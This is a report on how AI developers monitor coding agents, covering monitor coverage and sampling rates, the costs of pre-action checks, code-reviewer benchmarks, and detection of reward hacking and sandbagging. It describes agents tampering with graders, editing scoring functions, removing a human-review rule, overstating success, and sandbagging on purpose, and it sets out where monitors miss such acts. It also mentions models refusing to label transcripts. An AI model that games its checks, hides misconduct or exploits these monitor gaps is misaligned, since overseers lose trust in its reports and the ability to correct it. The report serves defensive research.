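An alarm can reveal something about the model as well as about one run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure alignment, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. Fixed tests cover risks that the developer already knows about, while real work includes situations that no test designer thought of, like the badly worded instructions in the access case.

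OpenAI also publishes some of what it learns. In September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct from the previous six months. Monitors used this way supply evidence for improving the model, and a developer that gave up on alignment would lose one of the main uses of its monitors.

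Feeding alarms back into training carries a risk, though. Suppose a developer lowers the builder's reward whenever the monitor flags it. The builder's expected penalty is then

(chance that it misbehaves) × (chance that the monitor flags misbehaviour) × (size of the penalty).

Training can reduce the number of alarms by making the builder better behaved or by making it better at hiding, and the developer sees the same drop in both cases. OpenAI's October account treats monitoring agents without giving them an incentive for obfuscation or evasion as a separate design problem. Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward removes the direct pressure to hide, but then the developer cannot simply train away whatever the monitors find.

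### Coverage and sampling at Anthropic

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several kinds of internal monitoring. Staff notice odd behaviour during ordinary work. An automatic system reviews use of the coding agent Claude Code after the event, and another check covers pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code.

The website ai.rud.is (2026) summarizes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and gives figures for how much the monitors see. In the table, "output" is what the model writes, including its reasoning where noted in the first column, and "input" is everything the model received beforehand.

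| Internal traffic | Monitoring model | What it reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6 | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent software | Claude Opus 4.8 | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | Input and output | 0.2% |
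| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8 | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Anthropic's monitor with the most complete coverage reads only an agent's output, so it lacks part of the context. If a builder writes "the fraud check is now off", this monitor cannot tell whether an engineer asked for that. A monitor that also reads the input can tell, but it has much more text to process, because an agent's input usually grows with every step. Anthropic uses this second kind of monitor most heavily where a tool call could have serious effects.

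Sampling works better against repeated misconduct than against a single bad act. If the monitor picks each impactful call independently with a chance of 25%, the chance that it reads at least one of *k* bad calls is

1 − 0.75^*k*.

With one bad call, the monitor has a 25% chance of reading it. The chance of reading at least one rises to 76% with five bad calls and 94% with ten. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance with ten bad calls would be only 2%. These are upper limits on the catch rate, since the monitor must also recognise a bad call when it reads one. The calculation probably understates how much of a long run Anthropic's monitor reads, because the input to a later call normally contains a record of earlier ones. According to ai.rud.is, roughly half of all the text from agent software reaches the fuller monitor at some point.

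A second stage then filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 runs a week, which Anthropic's researchers read by hand. OpenAI's March system produced a similar number, about 46 moderate alerts a week, though the two figures count different things. At both companies, a few specialists review a tiny fraction of the agents' work, and the monitors largely determine what those specialists see.

The coverage figures are harder to compare. OpenAI's March figure of more than 99.9% covers only coding agents, while Anthropic's table covers all kinds of internal traffic, much of which may not involve agents. OpenAI's monitor read whole sessions, but Anthropic's often read only part of a session. Both companies used their own models to monitor their own models, which raises the concern that a monitor might be too lenient with a builder so similar to itself.

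### Before the action or after it

The drawback of reading a transcript after the run is that the builder has already acted. During a half-hour delay, a builder that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions. IT Brief UK reports that in March OpenAI wanted to shorten its delay for this reason and hoped eventually to check actions before they take effect.

However, checking every action before it runs is slow. Of the 10,000 Codex actions in Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, 720 went to the reviewing agent. If each review took five seconds (an illustrative figure), those 720 reviews would add an hour of waiting in total, while reviewing all 10,000 actions would add almost 14 hours. A slower, more thorough monitor would increase the difference, so monitors that must respond before each action tend to be quick and to check for something narrow.

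A gatekeeper that checks one action at a time also sees less than a monitor that reads the whole transcript. In the access case, it might have approved every step, which is a reason to keep reading transcripts even when a gatekeeper has already examined each action.

How much a company should spend on checking an action beforehand depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *c* the monitor's catch rate and *H* the damage that a later check could not repair. Let *D* be the cost of the check itself, including the delay, *f* the false alarm rate and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking useful work. An advance check is worth having if

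*pcH* > *D* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of harmful ones. Each check costs 2 cents, and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, which costs $5 each time. Checking an action before it runs therefore costs about 7 cents on average. If the builder edits a file that engineers can restore for $10, a check prevents less than 1 cent of expected loss, so the company can let the edit go ahead and read the transcript later. If the builder is about to send refunds to 50,000 customers and the company could lose $500,000, a check prevents $400 of expected loss, so the company should check first.

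This calculation is weakest in its estimate of *p*. A company can estimate from past work how often its builders make ordinary mistakes, but it has little basis for estimating how often a builder will attempt something seriously harmful, especially when the builder is new. But for irreversible actions, *H* is usually so large that even a very small *p* justifies the check.

Probes are a middle option. They run while the builder works, so they can raise an alarm partway through a task without making every action wait for approval. Whether this prevents harm depends on the response to the alarm. If the alarm only starts a 30-minute investigation and the builder keeps working in the meantime, a quick harmful action can finish before the investigation does.

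A company can also make more actions reversible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts sandboxes first among its safeguards during research, when models are newest. The sandboxes are meant to keep a model's actions from affecting the outside world, which gives a monitor time to examine them. The payment company could get a similar benefit by holding refunds in a queue for an hour before sending them to the bank. The builder would work at full speed, and a thorough monitor could read the whole run in time to cancel the payments.

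## How well do AI reviewers catch ordinary mistakes?

How well any arrangement of monitors works depends on how often each monitor is right. Researchers know most about monitors' accuracy on honest mistakes in code, because running the program or waiting for users to complain usually shows whether the reviewer was right.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early AI reviewer from OpenAI. OpenAI trained this GPT-4-family model to read a question and ChatGPT's answer, usually a short piece of code, and comment on what was wrong.

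Training CriticGPT required code with known bugs, which paid contractors inserted. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug and described it as if reporting it in a review. The contractor also ran an AI critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule was not strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the code, and CriticGPT was trained on these ratings. Knowing where the bug was made the critiques easier to rate.

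CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues also tested natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had noticed. On these, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time, according to the paper. OpenAI's web summary gives the same 63% for a different comparison, between CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT.

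CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the real bug but also to report a false one. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted those they disagreed with, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Another experiment gives a rough idea of CriticGPT's precision. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. CriticGPT therefore found real faults that people had missed, but about three quarters of the problems it flagged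 were not confirmed as serious.

Tests on planted bugs and tests on natural bugs are both biased. The tester knows about a planted bug even if no reviewer would have found it, but the bug reflects somebody's idea of a mistake. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between their planted bugs and ChatGPT's own errors as a key limitation. Natural bugs are realistic, but researchers can only use the ones that somebody has already found, which probably explains why people found them easier to spot. Results on natural bugs are the better guide to how well reviewers catch honest mistakes, while planted bugs are closer to deliberate sabotage.

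### From a critic to a working reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues, who built the reviewer that now checks OpenAI's code changes, say CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for everyday use. CriticGPT was given a single block of code, while their reviewer can search the whole repository (all of a project's files and their history) and run the code.

On the refund page, for example, the diff, which lists only the lines that changed, may show the builder calling a function that sends money. Whether a second click sends the money again could depend on a safeguard in a file the builder never touched. A reviewer that sees only the diff has to guess, so it may raise a false alarm because it does not know about the safeguard, or miss the bug because it assumes a safeguard exists.

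Trębacz and colleagues tested AI code reviewers on recent changes to popular open-source projects, where any errors were natural, not planted, and had people judge the reviewers' comments. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. When it also had the repository and could run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

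More context does not always help, though. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of 350 pull requests with comments from human reviewers, tests models with the diff alone and with file contents added. The added files made the models worse at finding problems that depend on context, apparently because the models missed the relevant lines among all the others. An agent that looks up what it needs may avoid this.

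OpenAI tuned this reviewer for precision so that engineers would not bypass it. Trębacz and colleagues instead let the automated checks that grade a model's code during training raise more false alarms in order to catch more errors, because no engineer has to read those alarms.

In everyday use at OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues interpret these similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on code written by the same underlying model. The rates don't measure precision, since an author may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one, and they don't count bugs the reviewer missed.

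Such figures can mislead, because developers also resolve comments that aren't about bugs. For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers made on 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned code that did the wrong thing, compared with 89% for Codex. Many of Copilot's other comments were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code.

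Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In 67, the developer rejected the suggestion as incorrect. In another 112, the code was written that way on purpose, for reasons the reviewer did not know. A better model might still make this last kind of mistake unless somebody writes the reasons down.

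Companies can also count the comments that engineers mark as wrong. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers marked under 1% of findings from the company's review tool as wrong. The tool's precision could still be well below 99%, because engineers may ignore a comment they think is useless instead of marking it.

### Independent tests on natural bugs

AI reviewers now check a lot of AI-written code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and found that AI tools had reviewed at least 248,641 of them. Nearly all of this activity took place after March 2025. These counts don't measure how well the tools catch mistakes, so other researchers have tested AI reviewers on code with known bugs.

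*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, the largest of these tests. A "lights-off" factory is one where AI both writes and reviews the code with little human supervision. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, searched the history of 98 open-source projects for natural bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the change that introduced it, restored the project to its state at that moment, and asked an AI agent to review the change without telling it that there was a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the 1,000 bugs before the merge, and the rest were found only afterwards.

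The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most important comments in 71.9% of cases. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The best model in the comparison had managed 47.7% in February 2026, so the top score rose 24 percentage points in five months. At that pace, the July results probably understate what reviewers can do now.

The agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had also caught, but only 64.2% of the ones that surfaced after the merge. The second figure matters more to a company that already has human reviewers. People and the agent together would have caught

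50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

of all the bugs. The drop from 79.6% to 64.2% also suggests that bugs nobody has found yet could be harder still. If so, the agent's catch rate on all bugs, known and unknown, is lower than 71.9%.

If reviewers missed 28% of bad changes instead of 20%, the payment company's builder could submit only about 7 bad changes per 100, rather than 10, before more than 2 got through. The miss rate may be even higher on the company's private code. Yang and colleagues built another 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company, and performance was up to 25.5% lower on these than on the public tasks. Reviewers could see the bug from the diff alone in 23% of the private tasks, compared with 46% of the public ones, but this difference explained only about a fifth of the performance gap. Models may also have seen the public projects in training, possibly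 including the later fixes.

When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across the leading models, 95.6% of reviews opened that file, but only 56.2% diagnosed the bug correctly. In one task, the author's description and a comment in the code both stated what the code was supposed to do, but the code did something else. Every model's review treated the description as accurate. A builder that honestly misunderstands its own work can mislead a monitor in the same way.

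Other benchmarks from 2026 give much lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 natural defects from open-source Python projects, and the best system found about a third of them. Most of the difference from CRBugBench probably comes from the choice of models, because GPT-5-mini, a small model tested in both studies, found 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of CRBugBench's post-merge bugs. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of those same bugs.

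Pereira and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Code Assist, which found only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the tool by its comments would rate it highly but still merge nearly all of these defects.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tested whether AI reviewers raise the same concerns as people. They took 234 comments by human reviewers on real code changes and, for each comment, wrote a test that failed until the code addressed the concern. An AI reviewer commented on the original change, a coding agent revised the code in response, and the researchers ran the tests. Depending on which of four AI reviewers was used, the revised code passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests. Counting every test passed with at least one of the four, the total was 41.5%.

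These scores partly measure agreement with one person's preferred solution. In one case, a human reviewer objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and wanted a field type with no limit. An AI reviewer noticed the same limit but suggested raising it, and failed the test. When Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the AI comments themselves, they judged 84% useful. So AI reviewers miss many problems that human reviewers mention, but they often find other real problems.

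None of these benchmarks measures the false alarm rate, because the researchers had no set of changes they knew were harmless. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming exercises, each with one solution known to be correct and one with a bug. Most of the bugs were planted. The models had to decide whether each solution met the written requirement without running any code.

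On one set of exercises, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of correct solutions when asked for a yes or no answer, and 73% when it also had to explain any fault and supply a fix. The share of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero, but only because it was rejecting most solutions, including correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate rose less, from 26% to 36%. In nearly half of all the false rejections, the model reported a logic error that did not exist, and in 14% it relied on a requirement that was not in the exercise. These models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are out of date. The effect of asking for a fix matters more, because many companies want a reviewer that also fixes the faults it finds.

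### When the reviewer rewrites the work

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that could replace the builder's work. The researchers gave 116 medium and hard programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex running GPT-5.5. One model wrote a draft program, then either the same model or the other one read the problem and the draft and submitted the final program. The reviewer could return the draft unchanged but could not run it. The researchers planted no errors in the drafts, and they used hidden tests to decide whether each program was correct.

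| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failures fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |

Codex was not a hopeless reviewer, since it fixed 21 of its own 33 failures. It did harm when it reviewed Claude because most of Claude's programs were already correct. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are correct, *r* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer repairs and *d* the share of correct drafts that it breaks. The pass rate then changes by

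(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*.

Codex repaired 3 of the 10 incorrect programs among Claude's drafts but broke 13 of the 106 correct ones, a net loss of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy. Review helps only if *r*/*d* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *r* is the share of incorrect programs the reviewer repairs, *d* is the share of correct programs it breaks, and *p* is the share of drafts that are correct. The ratio *r*/*d* had to exceed 2.5 for Codex's drafts and 10.6 for Claude's, and it would have to exceed 99 for a builder that is right 99% of the time. So as builders improve, it becomes harder to justify letting a reviewer rewrite their work.

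A reviewer that only flags problems doesn't change the program. If Codex had flagged those 13 correct programs, someone would have wasted time checking them, but the programs would still have worked. But if the builder automatically accepts every comment, a false alarm changes the code just as a rewrite would. The payment company could require its builder to respond to each comment by either changing the code or explaining why it didn't.

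One of the damaged programs began as a correct draft that kept its numbers in a sorted list, but Codex replaced the list with a different data structure and introduced an error. From reading examples, Xiang and colleagues suspect that helpful reviews mostly repair one detail, while harmful ones rewrite the program from scratch. Their instructions may have encouraged rewriting, since the reviewer always had to submit a complete program. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs any change. Xiang drew a different lesson when speaking to the technology publication LeadDev for *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), comparing the failed pairing to a junior engineer rewriting a senior engineer's code.

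The experiment is small and covers only one pair of models. The loss from 91.4% to 82.8% is only just statistically significant, and the two mixed pairings do not differ significantly. Part of the gain from reviewing Codex may also have little to do with catching bugs, since in at least one case Claude fixed a failing program by removing stray formatting that had stopped the grading software from reading it.

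On these problems, the better builder working alone was cheaper and more accurate than a weaker builder with a good reviewer. Claude alone got 91.4% right at a cost of $0.23 per problem, while Codex with Claude as its reviewer got 89.7% right at $0.44 per problem.

### Judgement and mechanical checks

Xiang and colleagues could count the 13 broken programs because they had tests, which the reviewer lacked. A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. It is a mechanical check, meaning it applies a fixed rule and involves no opinion. Programmers also use type checkers, which read code without running it and look for values of the wrong kind, such as a date where an amount of money belongs. For especially important code, they may write a mathematical proof that the program has some property and have a proof checker verify every step.

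These checks establish different things, and a faulty refund page could pass any of them:

| Check | What a pass establishes | How the refund page could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The code gave the expected result on the inputs tried | No test clicks the refund button twice |
| Type checker | Values of the wrong kind will not reach the parts of the code it covers | The refund is a valid amount of money, but the wrong amount |
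| Proof checker | The stated property follows from the stated assumptions, for every input they allow | The proof says that no request is paid twice, but each click creates a new request |
| AI reviewer | The model noticed no problem worth reporting | The model overlooked the double refund or trusted a misleading comment |

A mechanical check can give a much firmer answer than a reviewer, and a confident description in the code doesn't affect its result. But somebody has to decide what to check. An AI reviewer can notice that customers sometimes click twice even if nobody listed this as a requirement, though its approval is only as reliable as its record on similar code.

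A reviewer that can run code can test its suspicions. If it suspects that clicking twice issues two refunds, it can write a test that does this and check how much money leaves the account. It can then show the engineer the bug if a second payment goes out, or drop the complaint if not. Running code can therefore reduce both missed bugs and false alarms, even though reducing one usually increases the other.

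The results from OpenAI's reviewer fit this account, but Trębacz and colleagues reported only the combined effect of running code and seeing the whole repository, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Yang and colleagues found examples where agents caught a mistake because they ran the code. In one, Claude Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages, ran code from a video-downloading program on them, and found that it worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested. Reading the code alone would probably not have revealed this, because the result depended on what the pages contained. Yet on average, agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching.

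Jin and Chen propose filtering out false alarms by running the code. When a reviewer rejects some code and offers a fix, software runs both versions through tests to check the complaint. Asking for a fix had made the models reject too much, but this method uses the fix as evidence. The filter is only as good as the tests, though. If none of them covers the double click, the faulty original will pass and the filter may throw out a correct warning.

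The builder may also have written or edited the tests, and if it misunderstood the refund rule, it will probably repeat the mistake in them. Osmani advises engineers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code. A test written by the reviewer depends less on the builder's interpretation. The company can also keep that test and run it on every later change, so that it catches the double refund if the bug returns, even if the next reviewer misses it.

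## How well do monitors catch misconduct, and with how many false alarms?

Misconduct is harder to confirm than an ordinary bug. If an AI reviewer reports that a refund page pays twice, an engineer can check by clicking twice. But an agent that edits a failing test may be cheating or correcting a faulty test, and running the code doesn't show which. To measure how well monitors recognise misconduct, researchers therefore need transcripts that people have already read and judged.

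### METR's labelled transcripts

In June 2025, METR had a language model read the runs of o3, an OpenAI model, and flag suspected reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that this method had a very high false alarm rate.

Four months later METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), described in *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). It holds 10,919 transcripts of agents, built on 21 models, attempting 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, judging 1,014 harmless and finding some behaviour of interest in the other 1,676. METR presumes the unreviewed transcripts are harmless, but expects about 6% of them to be mislabelled and leaves them out when it scores monitors.

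The reward hacking in MALT happened without prompting. METR searched old runs for suspiciously high scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and people read every candidate. They found 103 runs in which an agent tried to get around the limits of its task. In one, the agent had to make a training script faster while still training the model, but it submitted the original model as the trained one. The search was less likely to find hacks with normal-looking scores and none of the search words, so the hacks in MALT are probably more obvious than those in real work.

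METR found hardly any natural examples of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways without getting caught, which gave 1,505 runs. The model often mentioned these instructions in its chain of thought, so METR had a second model edit out the mentions. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

METR's monitors read each transcript in chunks and gave it a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. Whoever runs a monitor chooses the score that triggers an alarm. METR compared monitors at the threshold where they flagged 5% of harmless runs, which was about as many false alarms as its researchers had time to read during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

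Researchers also report AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1. METR's best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

Some of the missed misconduct was obvious. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead altered the clock that the grader would read so that only a thousandth of the real time appeared to pass. A comment in the code described the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

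In METR's tests, hiding the chain of thought from monitors made them worse at finding sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. However, METR had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning, and a larger test found a big difference. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks at a 5% false alarm rate when it could read everything, and 44% when it saw only actions and their results. Monitors could therefore miss many more hacks if builders stopped writing readable reasoning.

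### The same test with newer models

METR later had AI agents read about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. This prompted *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), which repeated the MALT test with METR's prompt, using GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash alongside two of METR's original monitors. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

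In one case, every monitor caught o3 editing a scoring function to pass every submission. Its task was to build a system that solves a programming problem, and it had noticed that it shared a software library with the grader. It explained its plan in its chain of thought.

Compared with METR's 87% and 78%, detection has improved clearly in a year for reward hacking but barely for sandbagging. The comparison is rough because METR publishes only 7,179 of the transcripts and the two tests may not cover the same runs. Newer models may also have seen the published transcripts in training.

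The sandbagging figure deserves less weight than the reward hacking one because it comes from a model that was told to sandbag and often wrote out its plan. METR expects real sandbagging to be subtler, perhaps indistinguishable from the honest work of a weaker model, and advises against relying on transcript monitors to catch it. Someone might have to compare a model's results across many tasks to notice it.

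Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, which contains risky actions agents took while working for real users. They conclude that monitors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet suitable when a company has to catch nearly every case.

Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a reworded prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results stayed comparable. Their suspicion is probably right, since other researchers have used Opus 5 to judge thousands of coding sessions. Still, if an automated system treats a missing score as "no alarm", a refusal will make an unchecked run look like one that passed.

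### Misses and wrongful accusations

MALT is one of the harder tests. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined reward-hacking examples from eleven public collections into a common format and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 of them. The best had an AUC of 0.962. But the four strongest models with results on every collection were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two collections with long records of tool use, than on the rest. Their catch rates dropped by about 25 points or more. These results matter because a monitor in a company has to read long records of tool use. Length may not fully explain the drop, though, as Quan and colleagues note that the two collections also differ from the others in the kinds of misconduct they contain and in how people verified the labels.

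The choice of monitor matters even more for false alarms. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless examples, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%.

The TRACE paper, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), examines why models miss hacks. Some monitors took the user's satisfaction in the transcript as evidence that the work was sound. Others trusted the agent because it seemed aware of its own shortcomings. Monitors also tended to excuse hacks as poor engineering, even when given a more pointed definition of reward hacking.

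It is hard to correct this leniency without causing more false alarms, because honest failure can look a lot like cheating. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small test of this problem. An agent must match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or marking unfinished ones complete. It can also get a higher score than it deserves without cheating, by mistakenly recording wrong quantities. Kezendirane replayed every run to determine which had happened, then gave the same runs to several monitors.

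| Monitor | Cheating runs caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, told which two actions count as cheating | 13 | 20 |
| Small model, told to judge by the effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge by the effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | 14 | 1 |

With the small model, rewording the prompt reduced either missed cheating or false alarms but increased the other. A more capable model did better on both. These rates are imprecise because there were only 14 cheating runs. The two fixed rules easily performed best, but only because Kezendirane already knew which two tricks to look for.

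Kezendirane then tried a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The agent added easy orders from outside the task to its list and completed them, which raised the share marked complete. Gemini usually described this accurately but did not call it cheating in any of the 25 new runs. The small model flagged all 25, but it cited actions the agent had not taken, such as removing orders from the list. An engineer who looked for those actions in the log would not find them and might dismiss a correct alarm.

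A monitor's high catch rate on familiar tricks is weak evidence that it will catch new ones. The payment company could use fixed rules to catch the familiar tricks and reserve its model-based monitor for misconduct nobody has thought of yet.

Transcripts sometimes lack the evidence a monitor needs to identify misconduct. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged 40 runs from the task, the agent's transcript and the final result, without evidence from inside the grading system. It missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing. The sample is small, and the result is very different from those on MALT. The labels may explain part of the difference, because METR counts any attempt to cheat, and a transcript shows attempts. Whether an attempt changed the score depends on the grader's code, which the monitor in *BenchShield* could not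 see.

### How many alarms are real

Because misconduct is rare, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the payment company's builders complete 100,000 runs, of which 0.5%, or 500, involve misconduct. A monitor with a 98% catch rate, better than any measured on sandbagging, catches 490 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,500 runs, which adds 4,975 false alarms. Only 490 of the 5,465 alarms, about 9%, are real.

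Here is the same monitor at other rates of misconduct:

| Runs with misconduct | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,900 | 4,750 | 51% |
| 1.9% | 1,862 | 4,905 | 28% |
| 0.5% | 490 | 4,975 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 49 | 4,998 | 1% |

Catching all 500 cases instead of 490 would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0% to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate at which METR tested its monitors. OpenAI's March monitor had a false alarm rate far below that, but its miss rate is unknown.

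Checking the flagged runs with a second monitor can also raise precision. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, it confirms 480 of the 490 real cases and only 249 of the 4,975 false alarms. Of the remaining 729 alarms, 66% are real, and the company has missed only ten more cases. But the second monitor may well flag the same innocent runs. If it wrongly confirms half of the first monitor's false alarms, 2,488 remain and precision is only 16%. A second check is therefore more useful if it looks at evidence the first one didn't have, as an investigative agent does.

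Training can also lower false alarms, provided the reward is right. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors that question another model to uncover hidden behaviour. When they rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including harmless models among the targets. They found that the harmless models were necessary to keep false alarms low.

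### Counting misconduct without catching all of it

A company may want to know whether its builders misbehave more often than last month. For this it doesn't need to identify every bad run, because it can correct for the monitor's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

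In the example, the monitor flags 5.465% of runs, so the estimated rate of misconduct is (5.465% − 5%) / (98% − 5%) = 0.5%. This matches the true rate even though 91% of the alarms are false.

The correction works only if the company knows the monitor's error rates precisely. If the false alarm rate is really 4.5%, the same alarms imply a true rate of 1.03%, about twice as high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the monitor is weak. With a catch rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the company would divide by the difference, 0.1, which would multiply any error in the alarm rate by ten.

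The company can remove much of this uncertainty by reading a random sample of the alarms. If it reads 500 of the 5,465 and finds 45 real cases, the monitor has caught roughly 490 cases in total. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 0.36% and 0.64%. This takes less than a tenth of the reading needed to check every alarm, but leaves most of the individual cases unidentified. The company still needs a good estimate of the catch rate, which it can get only by looking for misconduct in some other way, such as reading unflagged runs.

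For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce had Claude Opus 5 check 8,600 coding sessions, from a public dataset and from its own staff, for misconduct. Whenever Opus 5 called a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best argument it could that nothing was wrong and then decided whether the verdict should stand. In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its own work, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. One agent removed the rule that required a human review, merged its code and then put the rule back.

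Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user, whose sessions may have contained more explicit rules to break. Rates like these depend heavily on whose work is sampled. Transluce also found it harder to detect omissions, such as a review the agent should have started but didn't, than things the agent actively did wrong.

The formula fails completely if a monitor never raises an alarm. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent made ordinary mistakes, such as mishandling a customer's confirmation of an order. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them.

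A monitor can detect a problem without protecting anyone if its findings are not used. The language model behind this check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the pass/fail decision did not use its notes or quality scores. The scoring form also had no category for this kind of fault, so the model filed 113 of 114 notes about confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice".

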